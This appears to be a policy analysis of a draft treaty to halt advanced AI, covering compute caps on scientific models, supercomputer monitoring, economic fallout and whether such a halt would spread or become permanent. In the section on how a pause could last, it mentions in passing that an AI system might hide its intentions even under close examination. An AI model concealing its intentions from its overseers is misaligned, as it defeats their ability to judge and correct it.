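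A second set of rules would require anyone whose chips have more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general models, methods for spreading training across many sites, and advances in designing and manufacturing AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on narrow AI would remain unrestricted.

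### Which scientific models the limits would catch

Training the largest biology models took more computing power than the ban would allow. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein-design model trained with just over 10^24 operations. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a DNA model that predicts which mutations cause disease and can generate new sequences. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Multiplying the parameters by the amount of data and then by six, a common rule that *C3P* (2026) also uses, gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Marrogi and McCarty also put Evo 2's total at about twice ESM3's in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*.

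Smaller models fall near or below the approval line of 10^22 operations. The first Evo model had 7 billion parameters and 300 billion letters of training data, according to Arc Institute's *Evo*, which puts it just above the line. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, too little to reach the line even at full speed. (Marrogi and McCarty's comparison with Evo 2 would put AlphaFold slightly above it, but they don't specify the version.) DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks, which is at most 2 × 10^22 operations and probably about half that.

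| Model | Approximate training operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (proteins) | below 10^22 | free |
| GraphCast (weather) | 10^22 | on the approval line |
| Evo 1 (DNA) | 1.3 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| Evo 2, small version | 1.0 × 10^23 | needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | just over 10^24 | banned without an exception |
| Evo 2, large version | 2.2 × 10^24 | banned without an exception |

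Scientists could keep using all six, but they would not get successors unless the technical body made an exception. A successor to ESM3 would have a reasonable chance of getting an exception as a medical project, though the United States or China could veto it.

Most scientific models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and the few with published figures range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. About one in five adapts an existing model, which usually takes much less computing than starting from nothing. For example, *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction* built on two older protein models and needed only four chips for about five hours, less than a hundredth of what the draft would allow without approval.

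How much biology would lose without larger models is uncertain. Biohub compared versions of ESM3 with 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters and found that the larger ones solved harder protein design problems. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biology back more than a shortage of computing does. If so, more laboratory measurements could partly make up for the lack of larger models.

The limits would affect more models over time. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much computing as the largest protein language models, such as ESM3. That puts them at around 10^23 operations. Their computing has been growing 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would take them to the ban line in about three years.

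The research restrictions may do more harm to science than the caps, because narrow AI borrows heavily from general AI. AlphaFold 2 and ESM3 rely on ideas from the transformer, a design that Google researchers invented for translating text. Evo 2's developers, who included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman during a sabbatical, created a new design that trains up to three times as fast as a transformer on very long sequences. Under the draft, a laboratory could not use such a design in a large training run until the technical body approved it. If the design also made general models much cheaper to train, the body might ban the research.

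### Supercomputers and university laboratories

Few laboratories own enough chips to need monitoring. A server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025, more than most academic laboratories could afford, as *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) points out. But *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) used 16 older Nvidia chips to analyse a million letters of DNA at a time with the small version of Evo 2. Together, those chips have exactly as much memory as the draft allows outside a monitored facility. A laboratory with more could move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as many scientists already do with rented ones.

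Shared supercomputers, however, would be monitored, since the draft's examples of clusters that need monitoring include "every supercomputer". Scientists use them to simulate the climate, new materials, fusion reactors and airflow over wings, often on the same kinds of chips that companies use for AI. These simulations don't train a model, so the caps on operations would not apply to them. They would still run under continuous inspection, and the technical body could order operators to switch off chips whose use it could not verify.

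It could also limit what the chips do. One option in the draft is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model. But a climate simulation also needs fast connections, since each chip simulates one part of the world and constantly exchanges results with the others. Limits on numerical precision would do less damage. Inspectors could block calculations with the short, imprecise numbers that AI developers mostly use, and still allow the long, precise ones that traditional simulations need.

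Nobody has estimated how much computing time science would lose. If inspectors only monitored computer use, the main burdens would be paperwork and delay, though some holders of medical records or trade secrets would be reluctant to show them to foreign officials. Military and weapons laboratories could negotiate more automated checks and less physical access. If inspectors slowed connections across whole supercomputers, the loss of computing time could be serious.

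### The end of an investment boom

A halt would also end much of the current spending on AI infrastructure. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Furman puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would look without the boom.

The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that went to imports, which do not add to American output. The boom in AI shares also led their owners to spend more, which brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

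These estimates are much smaller than a figure Furman published a year earlier. He calculated that almost all American growth in early 2025 came from investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation can easily mislead, because without the boom the country would also have imported less. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment contributes less to growth after subtracting imports.

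In Furman's model, if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. He notes that this is nothing like a recession. Lower interest rates would help other industries, which have been shrinking while data centres expanded, with spending on new factories down 22% over the past year.

The research firm Capital Economics expects an AI pullback to slow American growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. The firm thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, are more exposed.

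A halt could be worse than these forecasts suggest, because they describe investors losing enthusiasm, not governments banning the product they invested in. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since the 2022 release of ChatGPT. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose in shares. If a halt wiped $10 trillion off their shares, they would spend $270 billion less a year, about 0.8% of GDP. Panic in financial markets could deepen the fall.

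Debt makes such a panic more likely. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, more relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* notes that companies increasingly pay for it through forms of borrowing that hide the risk. The later a halt began, the more of this debt lenders would hold.

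Chipmakers would lose much of their business. Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, and it has grown since. The draft lets the coalition limit chip production to replacing old chips and expanding modestly. If sales have been doubling every year and chips last five years, the world's stock of working chips is about twice the last year's output, and replacing a fifth of the stock each year takes about 40% of that output. Sales would then drop by more than half and level off.

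A halt would do little harm to productivity at first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far. They also find that data centres have driven up the price of memory chips, so a halt might make phones and laptops cheaper for a while.

### The loss from freezing chip technology

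Most of the output lost in an investment slump comes back within a few years, as builders, engineers and savings move to other industries. The restrictions on chip research would cost more over time, because the gap between actual chips and the ones engineers could have built would widen every year.

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips, which AI developers use, had doubled about every two and a half years. If that pace would otherwise have continued, losing 20 years of progress would leave a dollar buying 1/256 as much computing power as it could have. Progress might have slowed anyway, because transistors are approaching physical limits. Bottlenecks also keep economic output from rising nearly as fast as computing power.

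David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about 0.6 percentage points of yearly growth in American output per hour between 2004 and 2012 to information technology. If freezing chip technology removed half of that, output would be about 6% lower after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 14% lower after 50. This estimate is rough, because the half is an assumption and programmers could offset some of the loss by writing more efficient software.

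This loss would add to the growth lost by doing without advanced AI. In the earlier worked examples, engineers keep improving every other technology as usual, including chips, which are among the most important.

The size of the loss depends on whether the technical body could restrict AI chips without restricting others. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of chip production to have little effect on other products, because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a phone chip. But factories make both with some of the same processes, so a ban on better manufacturing methods for AI chips could also hold back phone chips. The draft also says that governments might need to restrict research on consumer hardware if that hardware became good enough at training AI. A narrower ban that covered AI chip design but not general manufacturing research would cause a much smaller loss.

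### Why the limits might have to tighten

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as researchers find better methods. If that continued during a halt, a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. To hold capabilities steady, the coalition would have to divide all its limits by three each year.

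| Years into the halt | Ban above | Approval above | Chips allowed without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | about 2 H100s |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^19 | a fifteenth of an H100 |

After two years, the small version of Evo 2 would fall just below the ban's limit. After five, GraphCast would exceed it, and the small protein model that took four chips five hours might need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A fifteenth of an H100 is about as powerful as a mid-range graphics card for video games, so governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

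They propose to ban the research instead. If nobody finds better methods, the limits can stay where they are, and consumers and most scientists can carry on as before. They grant that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but hope this ban can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and think far fewer are essential to building the most advanced models. Many more people work on neighbouring topics, however. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and inspectors might interview some of them or track where they work.

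The ban would also have to work very well for a very long time. Suppose it cut progress from threefold a year to 20% a year, with the remaining progress coming from permitted work on narrow AI and occasional accidents. After 20 years the coalition would have to lower its limit from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^22, and AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast would still fall below it. After 50 years the limit would have to be about 10^20, which a laboratory with four H100s could reach within a day.

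## Whether a halt would spread to other technologies or fail to end

Limits that tightened every few years would bring more and more computing under the halt. Some critics fear that restraint would then spread to biotechnology, robotics or anything else that frightened people. Some also fear that a halt meant to last 20 years would never end.

### The precautionary principle

People who fear that an AI halt would spread to other technologies are partly worried about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. Under the weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against possible serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted this form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations summit in 1992. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce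 a technology. Scientists and activists stated a version of it at the Wingspread conference in 1998.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks hardly anyone could object to the weak form, but he argues that the strong form forbids everything, including itself, because acting and not acting both carry risks. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to guide decisions only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, such as the illnesses that an undeveloped drug would have cured.

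Supporters can argue for a halt without the strong form of the precautionary principle. They argue that one particular technology could kill everyone, and Sunstein himself favours extra caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But the draft treaty would put the burden of proof on developers, since experts would have to agree that alignment methods work for superintelligence before the halt could end. If legislators came to expect the same proof for every new technology, few technologies would meet the standard.

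A halt could spread to other technologies through legal precedent, if courts and parliaments copied the rules for AI. Agencies could also widen their own work, since regulators are blamed for accidents but rarely for useful products that nobody built, and inspectors with little AI left to inspect would have a reason to take on other technologies. Public fear of AI might turn into distrust of new technology generally. The most certain channel is the use of AI in other technologies, because limits on chips and research would hold those technologies back even if nobody intended it.

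### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of excessive restraint. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that the median American reactor under construction when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979 cost 2.8 times as much per unit of capacity as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Reactors got cheaper in South Korea, which kept building them.

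The Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed it were only part of the cause. Orders for American reactors had dried up before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive, and utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that nearly three-quarters of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules and badly run building sites each contributed to those expenses.

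AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries accept a net cost of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year, by resisting nuclear power. Fear of nuclear accidents also spread between countries. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) quotes an industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", and notes that accidents have led to cancelled construction projects around the world.

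Restraint spread much less from nuclear power to other technologies. Public fear did spread to things that sounded similar, but it seriously held back only some of them. Doctors now use radioactive substances in tens of millions of procedures a year. Hospitals did drop the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, now called MRI, partly to avoid alarming patients. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria without making food radioactive, suffered more, since many shoppers distrust irradiated food and few shops sell it.

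The restraint on reactors is now loosening. Fairley, in *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, describes an industry full of new projects and a revival of public support. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, review past and present efforts to reform the American regulator. One reason for the hurry is AI companies' demand for electricity to run their data centres. The AI Now Institute, in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, objects that the US government is approving reactors too fast to be safe. By removing part of that demand, a halt would probably hold back nuclear power more than any legal precedent would.

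### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, which recently covered less than 100,000 of the about 200 million hectares planted with GM crops worldwide.

European law defines genetically modified crops by how breeders make them. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law also covered gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. Negotiators did not reach a provisional deal to exempt many gene-edited plants until December 2025. This is the clearest case of a restriction spreading through legal precedent, and it delayed the newer technology by at least seven years.

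European caution also influenced poorer countries. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because its government worried about losing exports to Europe.

One example is Golden Rice, which its inventors announced in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, a condition that blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of delays in introducing the rice. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024, citing precaution.

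Regulators and activists caused only part of Golden Rice's delay. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and an improved one did not appear until 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found that breeders then struggled to get good harvests from it. The estimate of 1.4 million lost life-years therefore probably overstates the harm from opposition.

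European opposition to GM crops did not extend to all genetic engineering. Diabetics in Europe have injected insulin made by modified microbes since the 1980s, with little controversy. People could see how the insulin helped them, while the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. The crops also arrived just as mad cow disease was destroying trust in food regulators.

### Restraints that stayed narrow

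Dozens of countries banned cloning human beings after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Companies still cloned cattle, horses and pets. Some American politicians tried to extend the ban to cloning embryos for medical research, but the Senate never passed their bill. Britain licensed such research, and scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. The United States did restrict federal money for embryonic stem cell research, but mainly because of its much older dispute about abortion.

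The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons but not the biology behind them, and biotechnology became a huge industry under it. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The treaty placed little burden on legitimate laboratories partly because it was so weakly enforced, and an AI halt would need stronger enforcement.

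The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted eight chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It now covers nearly 100, including some replacements that companies had adopted, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The treaty widened, but its members debated and agreed to each addition, and people kept their refrigerators because manufacturers found substitutes.

These cases suggest that restraint stays narrow when governments ban a particular use or a listed substance, and when people can get most of what they want another way. It spreads more easily when the law covers a method that newer inventions also use. In several of the cases where restraint was broad, the restrictions were partly separate decisions with a shared cause. For example, the environmental movement opposed both nuclear reactors and GM crops, and would probably have opposed the crops even if nobody had built a reactor.

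A halt on AI would have features of both groups. The draft treaty sets numerical limits and explicitly permits narrow AI, which should help contain the halt. But the treaty also restricts research on general methods that many fields share and creates permanent inspectors, so the halt would probably spread to neighbouring kinds of computing. The historical cases give much less reason to expect it to hold back vaccines or batteries, except where those depend on AI.

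### How a temporary halt could last

The best-known case that a halt might never end is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Barnett, who expects AI to drive nearly all future growth, describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Or they could keep AI nominally legal under rules so strict that nobody could build it, which is roughly how he sees American nuclear power. US nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

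Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%, but his definition is broad. It covers any legal restriction that has no fixed end date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years, so it would include a halt that worked as its supporters intended and ended after 25 years.

He expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from close examination. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could also take up the cause. And if chips and methods kept improving during the pause, lifting it would allow a sudden jump in capabilities, so leaders would become more reluctant to lift it the longer they waited. (The draft treaty tries to avoid that by restricting research as well.)

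His main example of the second route is Germany, which ordered a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan and closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power years earlier, and had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. Japan also shut all its reactors after the accident. It badly needed the electricity and did lift its moratorium, but slowly and only in part, and by the end of 2024 it had restarted 14 of its original 54 reactors.

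Barnett also lists pauses that ended. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed under safety guidelines within two years. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017. The bans on his list that lasted cover human cloning, embryo editing and above-ground nuclear tests. Few companies stood to gain from any of these activities, and armies could still test bombs underground.

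### Who would have to agree to end it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban that nobody had chosen. He compares humanity to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Repeated delay could also happen without weakness of will. If decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each group has good personal reasons to wait another decade or two for a safer launch, and by then a new group with the same reasons has replaced it.

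Bostrom points out that competition would normally keep a pause from becoming permanent. If one company pauses while it is ahead, the pause ends when a rival catches up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a similar plan, in which a company resumes training if its example fails to persuade others to stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. But if the talks succeed, that reason to resume disappears. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide halt is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

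The voting rules would matter a great deal, since under the draft treaty either the United States or China could alone keep the halt in place. Suppose each government has a 20% chance of wanting to end the halt at each of the reviews, held every three years, independently of the other government and of its own past views.

| Who can end the halt | Chance that it ends at each review | Still in force after 20 years | Still in force after 50 years |
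|---|---|---|---|
| Either government alone | 36% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| One particular government | 20% | 26% | 3% |
| Only both together | 4% | 78% | 52% |

The 20% figure is only illustrative, and governments do not form their views from scratch every three years. If the two followed the same safety research, they would often change their minds together, which would make agreement easier. A government with lasting objections could keep the halt in place for much longer. A government that wanted to restart could also withdraw, though it would have to give up its large clusters of chips.

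Some supporters would accept a very long halt. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. People would use the time either to prepare for superintelligence, for instance by solving alignment, or to "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Voters who agreed to a pause for preparation might therefore get an indefinite one.

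### Whether investors would come back

A halt might also outlast its legal end because nobody was ready to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through rising investment and cheaper computing. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, which can change quickly, as it did shortly before the essay appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that share prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, leaving only cheaper computing to drive progress. The essay concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance to build it.

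But even if investment stayed low, cheaper computing would eventually let developers train models at the old scale again. If investors cut spending on training to a hundredth of its old level and computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, this would take about 17 years. Under the draft's restrictions on chip research, most of those years might come after the halt had ended. Investors would probably return sooner, as they did after the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s. Companies would also keep earning money from existing models during a halt, so the industry would not have to start again from nothing.

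Lost experience could be a bigger problem. After 50 years, nobody who had trained a leading model would still be working. American companies built two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia after decades with hardly any reactor construction. They finished, but about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. A collapse in investment and skills is therefore a good reason to expect a halt to last at least a decade longer than planned, but only a weak reason to expect it to be permanent.

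### Whether people would choose to restart

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt. She compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also finds it odd to assume that people today are so much better able to act than future people that we should make huge sacrifices to keep the decision in our own hands.

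Bostrom and Barnett's fear does not depend on people forgetting the technology. Germans remembered nuclear power and still gave it up. Grace's other point is stronger, since people who kept a halt going for 50 years might know something about the danger that we don't. But that argument holds only if they are free to end the halt, and under the draft treaty one government could keep it in place against the wishes of most of the world.

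Barnett's argument about enforcement supports Grace more than he intended. He notes that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens because a country can gain by refusing to cooperate, and a country that built advanced AI alone might gain far more. He therefore thinks a pause could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state. If he is right, an ordinary treaty is more likely to break down than to last forever. If advanced AI is more valuable, people would lose more from a permanent halt, but they would also work harder to end it.

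Existing lists of past moratoria are short and hand-picked, so a more complete history would help settle this question. A researcher could collect every temporary ban on a commercially valuable technology and check whether the more valuable technologies returned to use sooner. Barnett's examples tend to support that pattern, but nuclear power shows that a valuable technology can stay out of favour for decades.

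The first ten years of a halt would provide more direct evidence. Governments that meant to end it would fund alignment research and say in advance which results would be good enough. Share prices and university enrolments would show whether investors and young engineers expected chipmakers to grow again. How long the halt lasted would also depend on why people supported it. Bostrom thinks a ban is more likely to last if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it on practical grounds. Safety research could eventually satisfy voters who feared extinction, but not those who wanted to keep their jobs.

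## Whether slow growth turns into political and cultural decline

The longer a halt lasted, the more its effects would depend on how people reacted to slow growth. In the earlier worked example with a constant number of researchers, technology is still improving after 50 years, so economics alone gives little reason to expect people to end up poorer than their parents. Decline would have to come through politics, culture or institutions.

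### Zero-sum politics

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that growth makes people more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy, and that stagnation does the opposite. He explains why in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007). People judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. Those who live better than before care less about living better than their neighbours. When incomes stop rising, people can get ahead only by overtaking someone else.

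American attitudes to immigrants fit this account fairly well. Hostility grew during the farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, and Congress passed harsh limits on immigration in 1921 and 1924, after two recessions. It lifted many of them in 1965, during a long boom. But Friedman admits large exceptions, such as the Depression of the 1930s, which strengthened American democracy, perhaps because so many people were in trouble together.

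Surveys are a better test than selected episodes. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023 how far they agreed with four statements, such as that when one income group becomes wealthier, it is usually at the expense of others. They turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51. Older Americans, who grew up while the incomes of the poorer half were rising fast, scored lower than younger ones, who grew up while those incomes were rising slowly or falling.

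Young people might think this way in any period, so Chinoy and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, which covers countries that grew at different times. Among about 91,000 people, those whose country had grown faster during their first 20 years were less inclined to zero-sum thinking, after allowing for age. The effect is small. An extra percentage point of annual growth over those 20 years was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower. The estimate could understate what a halt would do, because the method removes effects shared by everyone born in the same year, and a halt would slow growth everywhere at once.

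Zero-sum thinking does not always lead to intolerance either. In the American survey, people who thought this way were more likely to support stricter immigration limits, but also universal health care and affirmative action. During a halt, support for tighter immigration limits would probably do the most harm, since aging countries would need foreign workers.

Support for extremist parties is a more direct sign of political damage. *Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016) used twice-yearly polls from 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. When growth was one percentage point lower, support for far-right parties rose by up to one percentage point, while support for the far left did not change consistently. To check that extremism was not itself slowing growth, Brueckner and Gruener used changes in the oil price, since price rises hurt growth most in countries that import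 a lot of oil.

Brueckner and Gruener point out that Friedman's theory does not explain why disappointed voters would choose extremists over the moderate opposition. They suggest that an extreme party offers its supporters a gain now but may turn on them later. Slow growth makes this gamble more attractive because voters have less future income to lose. In an earlier version of their paper, *Economic Growth and the Rise of Political Extremism*, they concluded that extremists were unlikely to win majorities in rich countries unless growth dropped drastically.

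Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, studied 365 elections in 18 rich countries since 1948. When growth is one percentage point higher than expected, radical parties' vote share falls by about 0.25 points, according to Daily Sabah's *Radical parties gain boost amid Germany's high inflation*. If only surprises matter, voters might react less once they came to expect slow growth. Unexpected inflation of ten percentage points raised the vote share of extremist and populist parties by 15% (from 10% of the vote to 11.5%, for example), mainly when real wages fell. A debt crisis that ended in high inflation could therefore do more political harm than slow growth.

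In Germany, the ifo Institute (2024) found that far-right parties gained up to 1.2 percentage points of the vote when the poverty gap, which measures how far household incomes fall below the poverty line, widened by one point. If poverty causes those votes, governments could limit the political damage of a halt by helping the poorest, even if they could not raise growth.

Bostrom lists zero-sum conflict among the possible harms of a pause. He worries that a recession and general pessimism could lead people to see life as a fight over limited resources, but he does not estimate how likely this is. In the worked example, growth in technology drops by about 0.9 percentage points over 50 years. If income growth fell as much, the European estimates suggest that far-right parties would gain at most a point. That could decide a close election, but it would not normally bring down a democracy.

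### Robin Hanson's forecast

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the economist Robin Hanson expects the world economy to shrink for several centuries, starting in about 40 years, while innovation almost stops. World population would fall too, and recover only because insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, kept growing. He expects these groups to discard many values and inventions that people now hold dear.

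His forecast depends on four premises:

- Most people go on having too few children, because they would not give up things such as long schooling, late marriage and gender equality to have more.
- Innovation depends on the size of the world economy, so it fades as the economy shrinks.
- Neither human-level AI nor much longer lives arrive first.
- Some insular groups keep both their high birth rates and most of their children for centuries.

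A permanent halt would largely guarantee the third premise. The second is weaker over a few decades than over centuries. Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that an economy at a given percentage of its peak size would innovate at no more than that percentage of its peak rate. A reader objected that innovation would then slow rather than stop. An economy shrinking by 0.5% a year would still be at 78% of its peak size after 50 years.

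As in Jones's model, slower innovation would make people poorer only if they also lost technology they already had. Hanson gives a reason to expect some loss. Modern industries can afford high fixed costs because they have so many customers. A chip factory, for example, costs about the same to build whether it serves a million customers or a billion. In a shrinking economy, companies would have fewer customers to spread these costs over, and would either keep repairing old systems at rising cost or abandon them. But this too would take a long time. If world population peaked at nine billion and then fell by a fifth, there would still be as many people as in 2011, when the world could easily support chip factories.

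The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, had 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. The number of districts has therefore doubled about every 19 years. The Amish population is now just over 400,000. If it grew at the same pace, it would reach about 2.6 million in 50 years, still under 1% of the American population, and would take about 180 years to match the current population of the United States.

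Israel could change much sooner. Ultra-Orthodox Jews make up about a seventh of its population, and the national statistics office has projected that they will be nearly a third by 2065. Only about half of ultra-Orthodox men have jobs, so the economy would suffer unless more of them found jobs.

Such groups can grow only if they keep enough of their children. About 86 to 90% of Amish children stay, according to The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*. With about five children per family and 88% of them staying, each generation is roughly twice as large as the last. At the same retention rate, growth would eventually stop if fertility fell to about 2.4 children.

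That would be a large drop, but Amish birth rates do respond to the outside world. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) describes a settlement in Ohio where fertility fell closely in step with the national rate. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, found that the number of births varies with neighbors' social attitudes. One commenter on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* suggests that people may stay Amish because they like conformity and community, not because they most want children. If so, families might have fewer children once farmland became scarce, and only about a third of Amish men still farm.

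Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that people partly inherit their tendency to have many or few children, which would eventually push the average birth rate back up. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, answer that inheritance is imperfect and that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the largest families.

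Population forecasts centuries ahead have little chance of being right. In the 1930s the demographer Enid Charles calculated that the population of England and Wales could fall below 5 million by 2035. A baby boom followed, and more than 60 million people live there now. Hanson used to expect rapid growth to continue. Even on his timetable, a 20-year halt would end before the decline began, and a 50-year halt would include only its first decade or so.

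### Complexity, inequality and lost skills

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued more generally in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure. In his account, the first additions take few resources and are useful, but later ones take more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has no reserves for an invasion or a run of bad harvests, and its members see little reason to keep supporting it.

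Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Conquest paid for itself while Rome had rich neighbours to plunder, but afterwards the empire had to pay its army out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less and less silver in the coins, and later raised taxes until some farmers abandoned their land.

Tainter's idea resembles the finding that it takes more and more researchers to produce new ideas. He and two colleagues reported in 2010 that American patents per inventor had fallen by about a fifth in three decades. In his theory, a new source of energy can postpone decline. Advanced AI might do the same.

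But the theory cannot predict when a society will collapse, because nobody can measure the overall return on complexity. The eastern half of the Roman Empire began with much the same institutions as the western half and lasted nearly a thousand years longer. Tainter later described how the eastern empire survived the loss of its richest provinces in the seventh century by simplifying its government and giving soldiers land in place of much of their pay. Modern governments under strain could also simplify.

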